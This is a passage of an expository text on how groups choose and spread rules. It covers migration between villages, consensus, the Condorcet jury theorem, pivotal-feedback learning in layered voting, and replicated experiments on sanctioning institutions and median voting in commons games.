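Migration may stop before the worse rule disappears. Suppose two villages have 20 households each, and a household earns 5 in the village that rotates grazing and 3 in the one that allows open grazing. If each pasture yields a fixed total, each household that moves to the richer village lowers earnings there and raises them in the village it left. After five households move, everyone earns 4 and no one has a reason to move, which leaves 25 households under rotation and 15 under open grazing.

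Newcomers can also bring the old rule with them. If the rotating village has no decision procedure, it can absorb six households that graze openly, because each original household still sees 19 of 25 others rotating, just over the three quarters needed for rotating to be its better choice. If a seventh newcomer arrives at the same time, the share falls below three quarters, and the original households do better by giving up rotation too.

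If the same village votes by majority and enforces the result, its twenty households can outvote up to nineteen newcomers. If changing the rule requires unanimity, one of the original households can keep rotation in force no matter how many people arrive. A high quota therefore makes a good rule harder to adopt but also harder to remove. It also protects bad rules, so even a large group of newcomers from a village that rotates grazing could fail to replace open grazing in their new village.

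### How far a common decision makes groups differ

Selection between groups works only if the groups differ. A common rule can increase these differences by making everyone in a group behave alike, but it can also reduce them.

Take the random camps of n herders again, with a fraction p of all herders preferring rule B. If each herder simply follows a private preference, the share of a camp that practises B varies between camps with variance

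p(1 − p)/n

If one rule binds the whole camp, the share is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability G, the height of the response curve at p, and the variance between camps is

G(1 − G)

With five members per camp and p = 0.5, private choice gives a variance between camps of 0.25/5 = 0.05. Under majority rule, half of the camps adopt B, so the variance is 0.25, five times as large. At p = 0.1, however, private choice gives a variance of 0.018, while majority rule gives only 0.0085 because fewer than one camp in a hundred adopts B. Camps with one or two supporters of B differ slightly from camps with none under private choice, but under majority rule none of these camps adopts B.

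| How camps of five decide | Variance at p = 0.1 | Variance at p = 0.5 | Variance at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member does as they like | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| One supporter is enough | 0.242 | 0.030 | 0.00001 |
| A random member decides | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Majority | 0.0085 | 0.25 | 0.0085 |
| Unanimity | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.242 |

In camps of this size, majority rule increases the variation when support is between about 15% and 85% and reduces it outside that range. A random decider always multiplies it by five, the size of the camp.

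Any binding rule that everyone obeys also removes the variation within camps. Under private choice at p = 0.1, most of the total variance of 0.09 is among members of the same camp, where people who shirk a costly practice can do better than those who follow it. A binding rule prevents this shirking, so majority rule can help a rare, costly practice even though it leaves fewer differences between camps, as long as some camps adopt the practice.

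The effect also depends on what a successful camp passes on. If new camps founded from it inherit its rule, the variance in the table determines how strongly selection favours B. If they inherit only their founders' preferences and then decide again, the strength of selection depends on the covariance between camps' rules and their members' preferences, which is p(1 − p)π(p), where π(p) is the pivotal probability. Under majority rule, this covariance is 0.094 at p = 0.5, compared with a variance of 0.25, and 0.0044 at p = 0.1, compared with a variance of 0.0085. Under a random decider it is 0.018 at p = 0.1, the same as if everybody did as they liked, because a random decider makes camps behave very differently from one another without increasing the differences in their members' preferences.

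### Consensus in an emergency

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks consensus has greatly strengthened selection between groups. In *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection* (1996), he argues that people facing an emergency such as a war or famine talk until they agree and then act together. Members who would otherwise have acted differently all follow the same plan, so its success or failure affects the whole group.

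In *The Natural Selection of Altruistic Traits*, Boehm (1999) extends the argument to the everyday life of nomadic hunter-gatherers. He claims that their egalitarian customs reduced differences in behaviour within bands, increased them between bands and kept free-riders from profiting. In many such bands, for instance, the best hunters bring in meat for everyone, and unrelated families share it with little quarrelling. A Mistassini Cree informant made it clear that refusing to share with a hungry person would break a deeply held norm.

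Consensus also had a practical purpose. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm explains that a bare majority that punished a bully could end up fighting the bully's allies, which would do more damage than the bully had. A band therefore needed near-complete agreement before it acted. Boehm suggests that the first band to overthrow its bullies would have set an attractive example, since its neighbours could see that each family head had gained independence and perhaps a fairer share of the meat. This would be the fast route of imitation, though he is reconstructing events that nobody recorded.

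Much of Boehm's argument concerns genes for altruism, whose spread is harder to explain by group selection than the spread of rules. He accepts that the high extinction rates of groups such as the New Guinea clans could drive cultural group selection, but he doubts that they could drive genetic group selection, because groups would have to die out about as often as individuals do. He therefore relies more on variation than on extinction. As Wiessner (1998) describes his logic in *On emergency decisions, egalitarianism, and group selection*, a published comment on his work, altruism can spread more readily once a group severely limits competition among its own members.

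Consensus makes members of a group act alike, but whether it makes groups differ from one another depends on how they reach it. Suppose villages of twenty have members whose positions on how much pasture to close are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the members discuss the question as equals, each village ends up near its average position, and the variance between villages is about 0.004, the same as if nobody had talked. If one very persuasive and talkative member wins everyone over, the variance is about 0.083, twenty times as large. Consensus therefore creates the largest differences between groups when one person dominates the discussion. Since this argument is about egalitarian bands, it needs more support on this point.

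An emergency can also push groups towards the same choice. If a drought leaves only one river flowing, every band may agree to go there, and selection can't favour one band's decision over another's. Among the Enga, all the men of a clan have to agree on how it deals with other clans. This case is closer to what Boehm has in mind, because Mae Enga clans fight often and about 18% of them die out per generation. But even there, selection between clans can act only on decisions that differ between them.

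*Cultural evolution of cooperation* (Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing, 2013) examined a similar problem by simulating two ways of learning, conformity and copying a leader. Conformity could help cooperation when successful groups replaced others, but it hampered cooperation when behaviour spread from group to group by contagion. A likely reason is that conformists copy whatever is common in their group, so they keep a cooperative group cooperative but also reject the few cooperative habits that reach an uncooperative one. Copying a leader promoted cooperation under a wider range of conditions. A leader who changes course can change the whole group's behaviour, much as a random decider can turn a rare preference into the group's decision.

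### Copying the group or its richest member

People who look at a successful group have to choose which member to copy. In a group of five, for example, each cooperator pays 1 into a common pot, which the group triples and divides equally among all members. With four cooperators, every member receives 2.4, which leaves each cooperator with 1.4 after the contribution and the free-rider with 2.4. A visitor who copies the richest member therefore learns to free-ride, while one who copies a random member has a four-in-five chance of learning to cooperate.

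*When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies how people choose whom to copy when they belong to several groups at once. A learner first picks one of their own groups and then a member of it. Success can influence the choice of group, the choice of member, or both. Cooperation did best when learners favoured successful groups but chose among the members at random. In each of 24 networks based on real contacts, such as co-authorship and political collaboration, cooperation needed the smallest return on contributions to be favoured under this rule. Across the five political networks, the required return was on average about eight times as high if learners also favoured successful members, and nearly twelve times as high if they looked only at members' success.

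In the model, people copy the other person's way of learning along with their behaviour. Cooperators tended to end up favouring successful groups, and free-riders were least likely to do so, so the way of learning and the behaviour reinforced each other. These results assume that payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy, and they concern groups whose members can each choose whether to contribute. In a village with a binding and well-enforced rule, no member gets rich by breaking it, so copying the richest person does less harm.

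Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, use a similar phrase for nearly the opposite arrangement. In their model, people from two populations play with members of both but copy only members of their own. This can steady the mix of behaviour within each population, but it doesn't raise the long-run level of cooperation overall. Because neither population learns from the other, one that starts with four times as many cooperators per free-rider as the other keeps that advantage forever.

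### When good behaviour spreads without the rule

Contact between groups can also make a rule less worth adopting. *Source-sink behavioural dynamics limit institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2022) models a helpful behaviour that spreads from person to person, within and between groups, and that people gradually abandon. Each group has an institution with a strength from 0 to 5. A stronger institution makes the behaviour spread faster among members but places a greater burden on the group. Groups tend to move one step up or down, towards strengths that seem to be associated with better results.

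Groups that copy more successful neighbours can end up with weaker institutions if behaviour also spreads between groups. Suppose each person who adopts the behaviour adds 0.18 to the group's result, and each level of institution costs 0.5. A group of twenty at level 3 with 18 adopters gets 18 × 0.18 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.74. A neighbouring group at level 1 with six adopters gets 0.58 and would benefit from copying the level 3 institution. But if contact between the groups raises its number of adopters to 13, it gets 1.84 and appears to have the better institution. The level 3 group may then weaken its own institution, although both groups depend on the behaviour that institution produces.

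In the simulations, more contact between groups led to weaker institutions and less of the behaviour overall. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues call this institutional free-riding. The model uses the same number for how readily behaviour spreads between groups and how readily groups copy each other's institutions, so it can't show what would happen if groups copied rules quickly but behaviour rarely spread between them.

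Groups in the model can also get trapped because they change by one level at a time. In one case, about 20% of groups had no institution and about 25% were at level 3, while very few were at levels 1 or 2, which did worse than either. A village with no institution would likewise gain nothing from appointing one watchman and might lose. A village meeting could in principle vote in watchmen, fines and closing dates together and skip the intermediate levels, but the model cannot test this because it has no decision procedure.

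Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues mention food safety in Maine as a possible real-world example. Many small towns there have relaxed their food safety standards. As long as residents eat mostly food produced under stricter rules elsewhere, few fall ill, and other towns see little reason not to relax theirs too.

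## When nobody knows which rule is better

Two herders who both want the village to prosper can still disagree about rotation, because one expects it to feed more animals and the other doesn't. Their disagreement is about facts, so one of them is wrong. The village needs an aggregation rule that turns many uncertain judgements into one decision that is likely to be correct.

### The jury theorem

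In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority picks the better of two options. He assumed that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the others' chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these assumptions a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size), and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

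The calculation is the same as for the response curve under majority rule, except that p is now the chance that a member judges correctly. If each herder is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if each herder is right only 40% of the time, those majorities are right only 32% and 15% of the time, so the village would do better to let one random member decide.

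### Shared evidence and copying

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but they don't make voters independent. Herders who watched the same trial of rotation in the same drought tend to make the same mistake. The encyclopedia lists other shared causes of error, such as language, methods, or even heat and noise in the room where people decide.

Suppose the evidence is sound in four villages out of five, and herders there are right two times in three. In the fifth village the evidence is misleading, and herders are right only one time in three. On average a herder is still right 60% of the time, but in the fifth village a majority vote will probably be wrong however many herders take part, and almost certainly wrong if the number is very large.

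Copying other people's votes does more damage. Suppose herders announce their votes one at a time. Once one option is two votes ahead, it makes sense for the next herder to vote for it too, whatever their own view, because two other people's judgements outweigh one's own. Everyone after that does the same, so their votes add no information.

| How herders form their votes | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Very large majority is right |
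|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 85% | Almost always |
| From shared evidence, misleading in one village in five | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| In turn, following any lead of two | 67% | 69% | 69% |

With copying, the twentieth or thousandth voter hardly matters, because the first few have nearly always settled the result.

Treating villages with sound and misleading evidence separately does not rescue the theorem. The herders' errors may well be independent within each kind of village, but herders with misleading evidence are more often wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's other assumption. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. They add that this result restores the importance of deliberation and education,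 which seem unnecessary if a large enough crowd is always right. In the example, better evidence could raise the 80% ceiling, which stays in place no matter how many voters are added.

Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. Suppose 55% of questions are easy, and herders answer them correctly 90% of the time. The rest are deceptive, and herders answer them correctly only 40% of the time. One herder is then right 67.5% of the time, a majority of three 69%, and a majority of 25 only 62%. The large group gains little on easy questions, which small groups already get right, and loses a lot on deceptive ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond collective intelligence*, note that researchers in political science, biology and cognitive science have independently found that smaller groups sometimes decide better.

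In *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021) find that people who follow others instead of evaluating the options impair the group's choice only when their share of the group exceeds a critical level.

What people can see of one another also matters. *Rational groupthink* models people who keep receiving private information and watch what everybody else does. If the information has bell-shaped errors, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who tell each other everything they know, because the members of the larger group ignore their own information and repeat the same choice for long periods. Four herders who describe what they saw on their pastures may therefore learn faster than a whole valley of herders who only see how the others vote.

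### A question that one vote cannot answer

Wang and colleagues study people who each see only part of the question, unlike the herders so far, who each judged all of it. Suppose rotation is better than open grazing next season if the season is wet and herds are large, because the pasture needs rest and can recover. It is also better if the season is dry and herds are small, because half the pasture is enough and the rest needs protection. Open grazing is better in the other two cases. In a wet season with small herds, closing half the pasture is pointless, and in a dry season with large herds, it leaves the animals too little to eat.

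Each member watches one factor, such as the rain, and multiplies its value by a personal coefficient to get an opinion. A positive number supports rotation, a negative one opposes it, and a larger number counts for more. Some members watch nothing and always give the same opinion. If the village adds up all the opinions, the total is

K0 + K1 × rain + K2 × herds

where the Ks are the members' combined coefficients. Let rain be +1 in a wet season and −1 in a dry one, and let herds be +1 if they are large and −1 if they are small. The totals for the two situations in which rotation is better add up to 2K0, which must be positive if the village is to choose rotation in both. The totals for the other two situations also add up to 2K0, which must be negative if the village is to reject rotation in both. No coefficients can satisfy both conditions. Rewards can change which coefficients people use,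 but they can't change this sum, so a single vote fails under any reward.

Two layers of voting can solve the problem. Suppose the village splits into three groups, each group votes, and the majority of groups decides.

| Group | Wet, large herds | Wet, small herds | Dry, large herds | Dry, small herds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member favours rotation if it is wet, one if herds are large, and one always opposes it | Yes | No | No | No |
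| One member favours rotation if it is dry, one if herds are small, and one always opposes it | No | No | No | Yes |
| All members always favour it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Village decision** | Yes | No | No | Yes |

This village is right every time, even though hardly any of its members have a sensible view of rotation and those in the third group ignore the season.

Whether a group needs layered voting depends on how much each member knows. A herder who saw both the rain and the herds could give the right answer alone, and two herders who talked before voting could also reach it. Wang and colleagues describe layered voting as the only form of majority voting that can solve such problems, but this is true only if voters judge in the simple ways modeled in the paper and don't talk first.

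### Paying only pivotal opinions

In the model, group members learn their opinions by payoff-biased copying within their own group, so what they learn depends on what earns a payoff. They try a random new strategy instead 2% of the time.

Paying people for being right fails even on simple problems. Everyone ends up watching the single most informative factor, and the information in the others is lost. A better scheme, which Wang and colleagues call feedback, pays a member

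opinion × (true answer − collective answer)

where both answers are +1 for yes or −1 for no. Members earn nothing when the population is right. When it is wrong, those who disagreed with it gain and those who agreed with it lose. With a single vote, this leads to near-perfect accuracy on linear problems, in which each factor always pushes the answer in the same direction by a fixed amount, even when there are 100 factors.

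With two layers and a problem like the rotation one, feedback does no better than guessing, because it also rewards people whose groups had no effect on the result. Marginal feedback gives the same reward, but only to members whose opinion is at least as large as their group's total, ignoring sign. Such an opinion is pivotal, because removing or doubling it would change the group's verdict.

For instance, suppose the true answer is yes and the population says no, so the difference between the answers is 2. In a group whose opinions add up to −0.5, a member with an opinion of +1 earns 2, since one more opinion like it would have turned the group to yes. A member with an opinion of −1 loses 2, since the group would have said yes without it. In a group whose opinions add up to −8, members with these opinions neither earn nor lose anything.

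Wang and colleagues simulated about 10,000 people in 101 groups. With marginal feedback, the population reached 92–97% accuracy on four two-factor problems, where the boundary between yes and no was a straight line, a pair of crossing lines, a parabola or a circle. On problems like the rotation example, the accuracy of a single vote stayed at chance, about 50%, with either kind of feedback.

They also give a mathematical reason for the improvement. Copying better-paid group members tends to reduce a quantity that combines how often the population is wrong with how large the majority is when it is wrong. As this quantity falls, the population's minimum possible accuracy rises. Accuracy can still dip temporarily, and it need not reach 100%.

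This whole population shares one decision, whereas each camp of five lived under its own. A correct answer therefore benefits everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to copy one member over another. Somebody has to find out the true answer, work out who was pivotal and reward them. The simulated people also make many predictions before they compare payoffs, and a village that sees one result per season could need decades to make as many.

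Wang and colleagues see a real-world counterpart to marginal feedback in the attention that campaigns give to swing voters and closely divided states. They suggest that this attention, often considered a defect of democracy, may help the electorate learn. The comparison is incomplete because campaigns court swing voters whether or not those voters are right, while marginal feedback penalises a pivotal member who helps bring about a wrong decision.

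### Why a middling number of groups does best

If the whole population forms one group, there is only a single vote. If it splits into 5,000 pairs, each member has only one other person to copy, so members come across few strategies. Accuracy on non-linear problems is therefore highest with an intermediate number of groups. In the model, the population needs different opinions within each group and different verdicts across groups, but at a fixed population size, increasing one reduces the other. On linear problems, one group is best, and splitting it slightly reduces accuracy.

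As a population grows, it should mostly add groups instead of enlarging them, since the best group size grows only slowly. In support, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018), in which averaging the estimates agreed on by a few five-person groups was more accurate than averaging a far larger number of independent estimates. However, the people in those groups talked to each other, unlike those in the simulated groups.

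More layers help with harder problems. With six factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. Members earn a payoff only if they are pivotal at every level. In a three-layer system, this means that a member's opinion could change the local group's verdict, and that verdict could change the larger group's. Dropping either condition lowers accuracy. But members are rarely pivotal at several levels at once, so deeper systems learn more slowly and need members to respond more strongly to differences in payoff.

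### Voters as a neural network

The population that evolves has the same structure as a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network that passes information through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs and switches on or off depending on the total, just as a group adds up opinions and announces yes or no. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with one layer can't solve problems like the rotation example.

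The learning is similar too. Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each unit would alter the final output and adjusts the unit accordingly. A small change in one person's opinion alters a vote only when the vote is nearly tied, so rewarding pivotal members approximates this calculation. Wang and colleagues conclude that natural populations could arrive at the central learning rule of modern AI by imitation alone. Their simulations support this for populations that already have layers and already reward pivotal opinions, but don't show how either would arise. They also leave open how layers form and dissolve.

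The model is also about prediction, where one answer is correct for everybody. If opening a market enriches cattle-keepers and ruins goat-keepers, the two groups may agree on every fact and still vote differently, and greater accuracy will not resolve their disagreement. Wang and colleagues leave partisan voters, who prefer an outcome before they see any evidence, for later work.

### Adding up what people say or what they value

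When people want different things, a procedure can still change what they want. In *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, Segovia-Martin and Tamariz (2021) simulate people who exchange opinions in pairs while an institution, such as an online platform, shows everyone a summary of the population's views. The summary is proportional, so an opinion with 30% support gets 30% of the weight. People are influenced by the summary but not bound by it.

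The institution can summarise either of two things. An opinion-aggregating institution counts what people have just said. A value-aggregating institution averages how much each person values every option, including the ones they didn't mention. After each round, a person's value for an option they have come across becomes

ε × institution's value + (1 − ε) × (own value + 1 if they just expressed it, or + 0 if not) / 2

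where ε is the institution's influence. For example, somebody who values rotation at 0.4, has just spoken in favour of it and sees a summary of 0.6 will value it at 0.65 if ε is 0.5.

A simplified case shows why the type of summary matters. Ten villagers each value rotation at 0.6 and open grazing at 0.4, speak for one or the other with those probabilities, and fully adopt whatever the summary shows (ε = 1). If the institution averages their values, it reports 0.6 and 0.4 every time, and nothing changes. If it counts how many speak for each rule, the result varies by chance. Seven might speak for rotation in the first round, so everyone then values it at 0.7, and in the next round perhaps eight speak for it. These chance shifts continue until everyone speaks for the same rule, typically after a dozen or so rounds. The villagers end up unanimous for rotation 60% of the time and for open grazing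 40% of the time, so their agreement is no sign that they have found the better rule.

The full simulations show the same contrast when influence is strong and people's values affect what they say. Counting expressed opinions moved people away from their original values towards a shared view. Averaging values preserved the initial differences, so a population that began as two opposed camps usually stayed polarised. With moderate influence (ε = 0.5), both institutions led to agreement because people's own statements could then shift their values.

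Even a weak institution had some effect. Without any influence, none of the simulated populations reached complete agreement within 100 rounds, but 1.5% did at ε = 0.05 and 6% at ε = 0.1. Segovia-Martin and Tamariz point out that no opinion in their model is truer than another, so the model can't show whether a population agrees on something good. Quick agreement is useful to a village choosing between equally good conventions, but when one rule is better, the same process could remove that rule before anyone has tested it.

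### Early favourites

People who share accurate results can also settle too soon. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested this with a hiring game. Ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups of candidates to hire from, and learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everybody's. In some games one group of candidates was best, and in others all ten were equally good.

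The managers were either computer programs that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, copies of GPT-4o (an older OpenAI language model), or people recruited online, 2,000 in all. The last column of the table uses entropy, a measure of how evenly managers spread their hires over the ten groups.

| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing when one group was best | Fall in evenness from sharing when all were equal |
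|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | 58% |
| People | 50 | 17% | 49% |

The rows are hard to compare because the games differed greatly in length. Within each row, sharing results helped managers find the best group when there was one, but also made them favour some groups over others when there wasn't. When all candidates were equally good, GPT-4o managers who shared results made about 80% of their hires from one group. Among people who shared results, one group received more than half of the final hires in over 78% of games. The later *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased* adds hiring professionals and finds the same pattern.

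Early luck may also mislead managers who work alone, but their luck differs, so they favour different groups. When managers pool results, one lucky hire raises everyone's opinion of the same group. All ten then hire from that group and learn little about the others. In the programs, more exploratory ways of choosing reduced this effect but did not remove it.

The concentration did the managers almost no harm, since every group was equally good, but it was unfair to the candidates they passed over. Fairness is not a concern with rules, so a valley that settles by luck on one of two equally good grazing rules has lost nothing yet. The danger is greater when one rule is better and early results happen to favour the other. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) starts from the finding that self-interested people who learn from one another's results may settle on a worse option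 and stop exploring, because nobody wants to experiment for the benefit of others. It examines whether letting each person make several decisions could prevent this. If someone has two tries and only the better result counts, they benefit from trying both options, and later people learn from the results. Similarly, a village headman with a single season in office would probably choose the rule that already looks best, while one with several seasons might try the other.

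### When the better rule changes

A rule that is favoured early can also become a bad one later. Galesic and colleagues call the way groups adjust to new problems collective adaptation, which includes changes in what members decide, how they learn from one another and whom they listen to. They argue that researchers should study this process instead of rating groups by their accuracy on one fixed task, because a group that has adapted well to one set of problems can do worse when the problems change than if it had never adapted.

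Suppose open grazing and rotation work equally well in the valley until the climate becomes drier, after which rotation is better. If all the villages settled on open grazing long ago, they have decades of results for that rule and almost none for rotation, and those few are from wetter years. Pooling those results more accurately would not help. A village that sometimes drew lots to choose its rule would have more recent experience of rotation, as long as somebody there still preferred it. While the two rules worked equally well, trying rotation would have done little harm beyond the trouble of switching.

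## Experiments in which groups choose their own rules

A modeler can change how a village decides and keep everything else the same. This is harder with real people, because a vote also affects what they expect of each other, and people who are free to move change the membership of the groups they leave and join. The experiments on tipping points and on votes for worse games did not vary the decision procedure. Other experimenters have varied it or let participants choose their own rules.

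### Moving to a community with sanctions

In the simplest arrangement, each person chooses rules only for themselves. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran an experiment of this kind in 2006, in which twelve people played 30 rounds and chose one of two communities to join at the start of each round. In both communities, members received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. The other community had no sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

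A member earns 40 per round if nobody contributes, and 52 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that most participants at first avoid the community with sanctions. Some who join contribute a lot and punish free-riders harshly, which makes the community poorer for a while. Once the threat of punishment is credible, members rarely have to carry it out. Its members then earn more than those of the other community, and nearly everyone joins it.

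The original experiment had only seven groups of twelve, so one group with a strong opposite result could have overturned the statistical finding. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same software and instructions in seven European countries, with twelve groups in each and 1,008 participants in total. The table shows behaviour in the final round. The last column, derived from the payoff rules, is the difference between what members would have earned from their contributions alone and what they did earn.

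| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without sanctions | Lost to punishment, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
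| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 | 1.6 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 6.0 |

Before collecting data, Lo Iacono and colleagues set three conditions for a successful replication. At least 75% of participants had to choose sanctions, with a majority doing so in significantly more than half of the groups, and both contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without. Five laboratories met all three conditions. Warsaw and Oxford did not meet the earnings condition, and Oxford also fell short on the share of participants choosing sanctions. Participants in Warsaw contributed almost as much as those in Utrecht, but punishment used up nearly half of their gains from cooperating. In Oxford it used up about 70%. Sanctions raised contributions in every laboratory, but how much they raised earnings depended on how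 much members punished.

Participants could see the average earnings of both communities before they chose, so comparing them was much easier than it is for a herder to judge a neighbouring village's grazing rule after a drought. The experiment also can't separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of who chose them, because the early arrivals included people strongly disposed to cooperate, who might have contributed more than others in any community.

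Gürerk then tested punishment and reward separately. A community that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward. In a community that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell. Participants who had seen results from earlier players were less reluctant to join the punishing community, and they reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment. This is a small example of cultural transmission shortening the costly early phase of a new rule.

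In another of these experiments, a team leader chose between rewards and punishments for their team. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but most had switched to punishment by the end. Teams with rewards did better at first, but their cooperation eventually broke down, while teams with punishment kept contributing. Most leaders therefore ended up choosing the same kind of rule as people who could move freely. No team decided by vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether a leader finds the better rule sooner than a majority would.

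### The same choice by moving and by voting

In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) compared two ways for participants to choose an authority: moving between communities and voting. One authority punished only people who failed to contribute to the common pot. The other also punished tax evaders, meaning people who contributed to the pot but did not help pay for the authority. When participants could keep moving between communities, they tended to choose the authority that did not punish tax evaders. When they had to vote once for the whole game and accept the majority's decision, they preferred the stricter one.

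A likely reason is that someone who moves to the lenient community can avoid the tax while others still pay it. A majority vote removes that option because the chosen authority applies to everyone. The comparison is close to a test of aggregation rules, since the two authorities are the same under both procedures. But voters also had to commit for the whole game, whereas movers could change their minds. People who had to commit individually might choose a stricter authority even without a vote.

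### Voting on how much to take

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which groups of five share a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the group takes no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another group of five strangers. If it takes more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another follows. A member's fair share of the 50 is 10 units, and the experimenters count anyone who takes more as a defector.

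The group that is playing earns the most under a rule that empties the pool, so restraint is efficient only if later groups count too. A line of groups that all take 50 can expect to earn 250 in total, compared with 100 if the first group takes everything. A purely selfish player in this game would vote to take 20, whereas a purely selfish household in the pasture game would vote for rotation.

The experimenters started 20 pools in each version of the game. In one version, members took whatever they liked, and 68% of them took 10 units or less. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only four were full when it began, and none was full at the start of a fourth. In another version, each member proposed an amount, and everybody received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools stayed full until their games ended, and 88% of members proposed 10 units or less.

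The number of careful members needed to save the pool helps to explain the difference. Suppose careful members always choose 10 and defectors always choose 20. Without a vote, one defector is enough to destroy the pool, so all five members must be careful, as if conservation required unanimity. With a median vote, only three members must be careful.

| How the group decides | Share of careful members | Chance that a group saves the pool | Chance that a pool lasts 15 generations |
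|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses freely | 68% | 15% | Almost none |
| Median vote, same members | 68% | 81% | 4% |
| Median vote, more careful members | 88% | 99% | 81% |
| Vote binds three of the five | 88% | 74% | 1% |

Under a median vote, a group's chance of saving the pool rises from 15% to 81% even if nobody changes their mind. But at 81% per generation, few pools would last long. Pools last because the share of careful members also rises. Hauser and colleagues suggest that this rise comes from people who are willing to hold back as long as others do. Under a median vote, such people don't have to fear that they will take 10 while someone else takes 20.

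The last row represents a version in which three members had to follow the median of their own proposals and the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations that reshuffled participants' real decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full vote. These figures are close to those in the table, although real participants did not take exactly 10 or 20. A majority decision achieves little if a minority can undo it, as in the village where eleven households vote for rotation and nine ignore the result.

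The full vote also still worked fairly well under harder conditions. Lowering the amount a group could safely take by 10 units reduced the chance of saving a pool by about 15 percentage points. Lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced the chance of saving a pool by about 5 percentage points.

The participants were American users of an online labour market who could earn up to a dollar on top of a 50-cent fee. The analysis includes only the roughly half who passed two comprehension tests. Each person decided only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about how groups learn. Hauser and colleagues add that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, inequality and corruption. But countries differ in many other ways, and a national election is very different from a median vote among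 five people.

### Recounting the same decisions

A vote can improve the outcome by changing how the group counts its members' choices or by changing the choices themselves. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) separate these two effects in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. Their game was similar, but a group could safely take only 40 units, and each generation had a 70% chance of being followed by another. Some participants knew the limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50.

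In groups without a vote, the pool refilled 17% of the time when members knew the limit and 23% of the time when they didn't. With a median vote, it refilled 88% and 85% of the time, respectively. The researchers then recounted the decisions people had made without a vote as if they were proposals in a median vote. For example, five members who choose 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20 units take 52 in total and empty the pool. If the same numbers are proposals, the median is 8, so each member takes 8, the group takes 40, and the pool refills.

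The table gives the share of groups that saved the pool in simulations that reshuffled the participants' decisions.

| How the group decides | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 19% | 8% |
| No vote, recounted by the median | 33% | 56% |
| Real median vote | 90% | 78% |

The recount accounts for 14 of the 71 percentage points that voting adds when the limit is known, and 48 of the 70 it adds when the limit is uncertain. The rest comes from people choosing differently because they know there is a vote.

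The total effect of voting is much more certain than this split. Few pools survived without a vote, so only two non-voting groups with a known limit (ten people) and three with an uncertain limit (fifteen people) made decisions after the first generation. The simulations run for 20 generations and draw all choices after the first generation from these people, so a few unusual participants could have shifted the recounted figures a great deal. In the calculation for the earlier experiment, recounting explains most of the improvement within a single generation, which is another reason not to rely on the exact proportions.

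Participants' expectations fit the explanation that many people hold back if others do. Without a vote, the amount people took depended mostly on the average amount they expected others to take, while with a vote it depended more on the median they expected. People seemed to understand whose choice would matter. The researchers did not pay participants for accurate predictions, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their own decisions.

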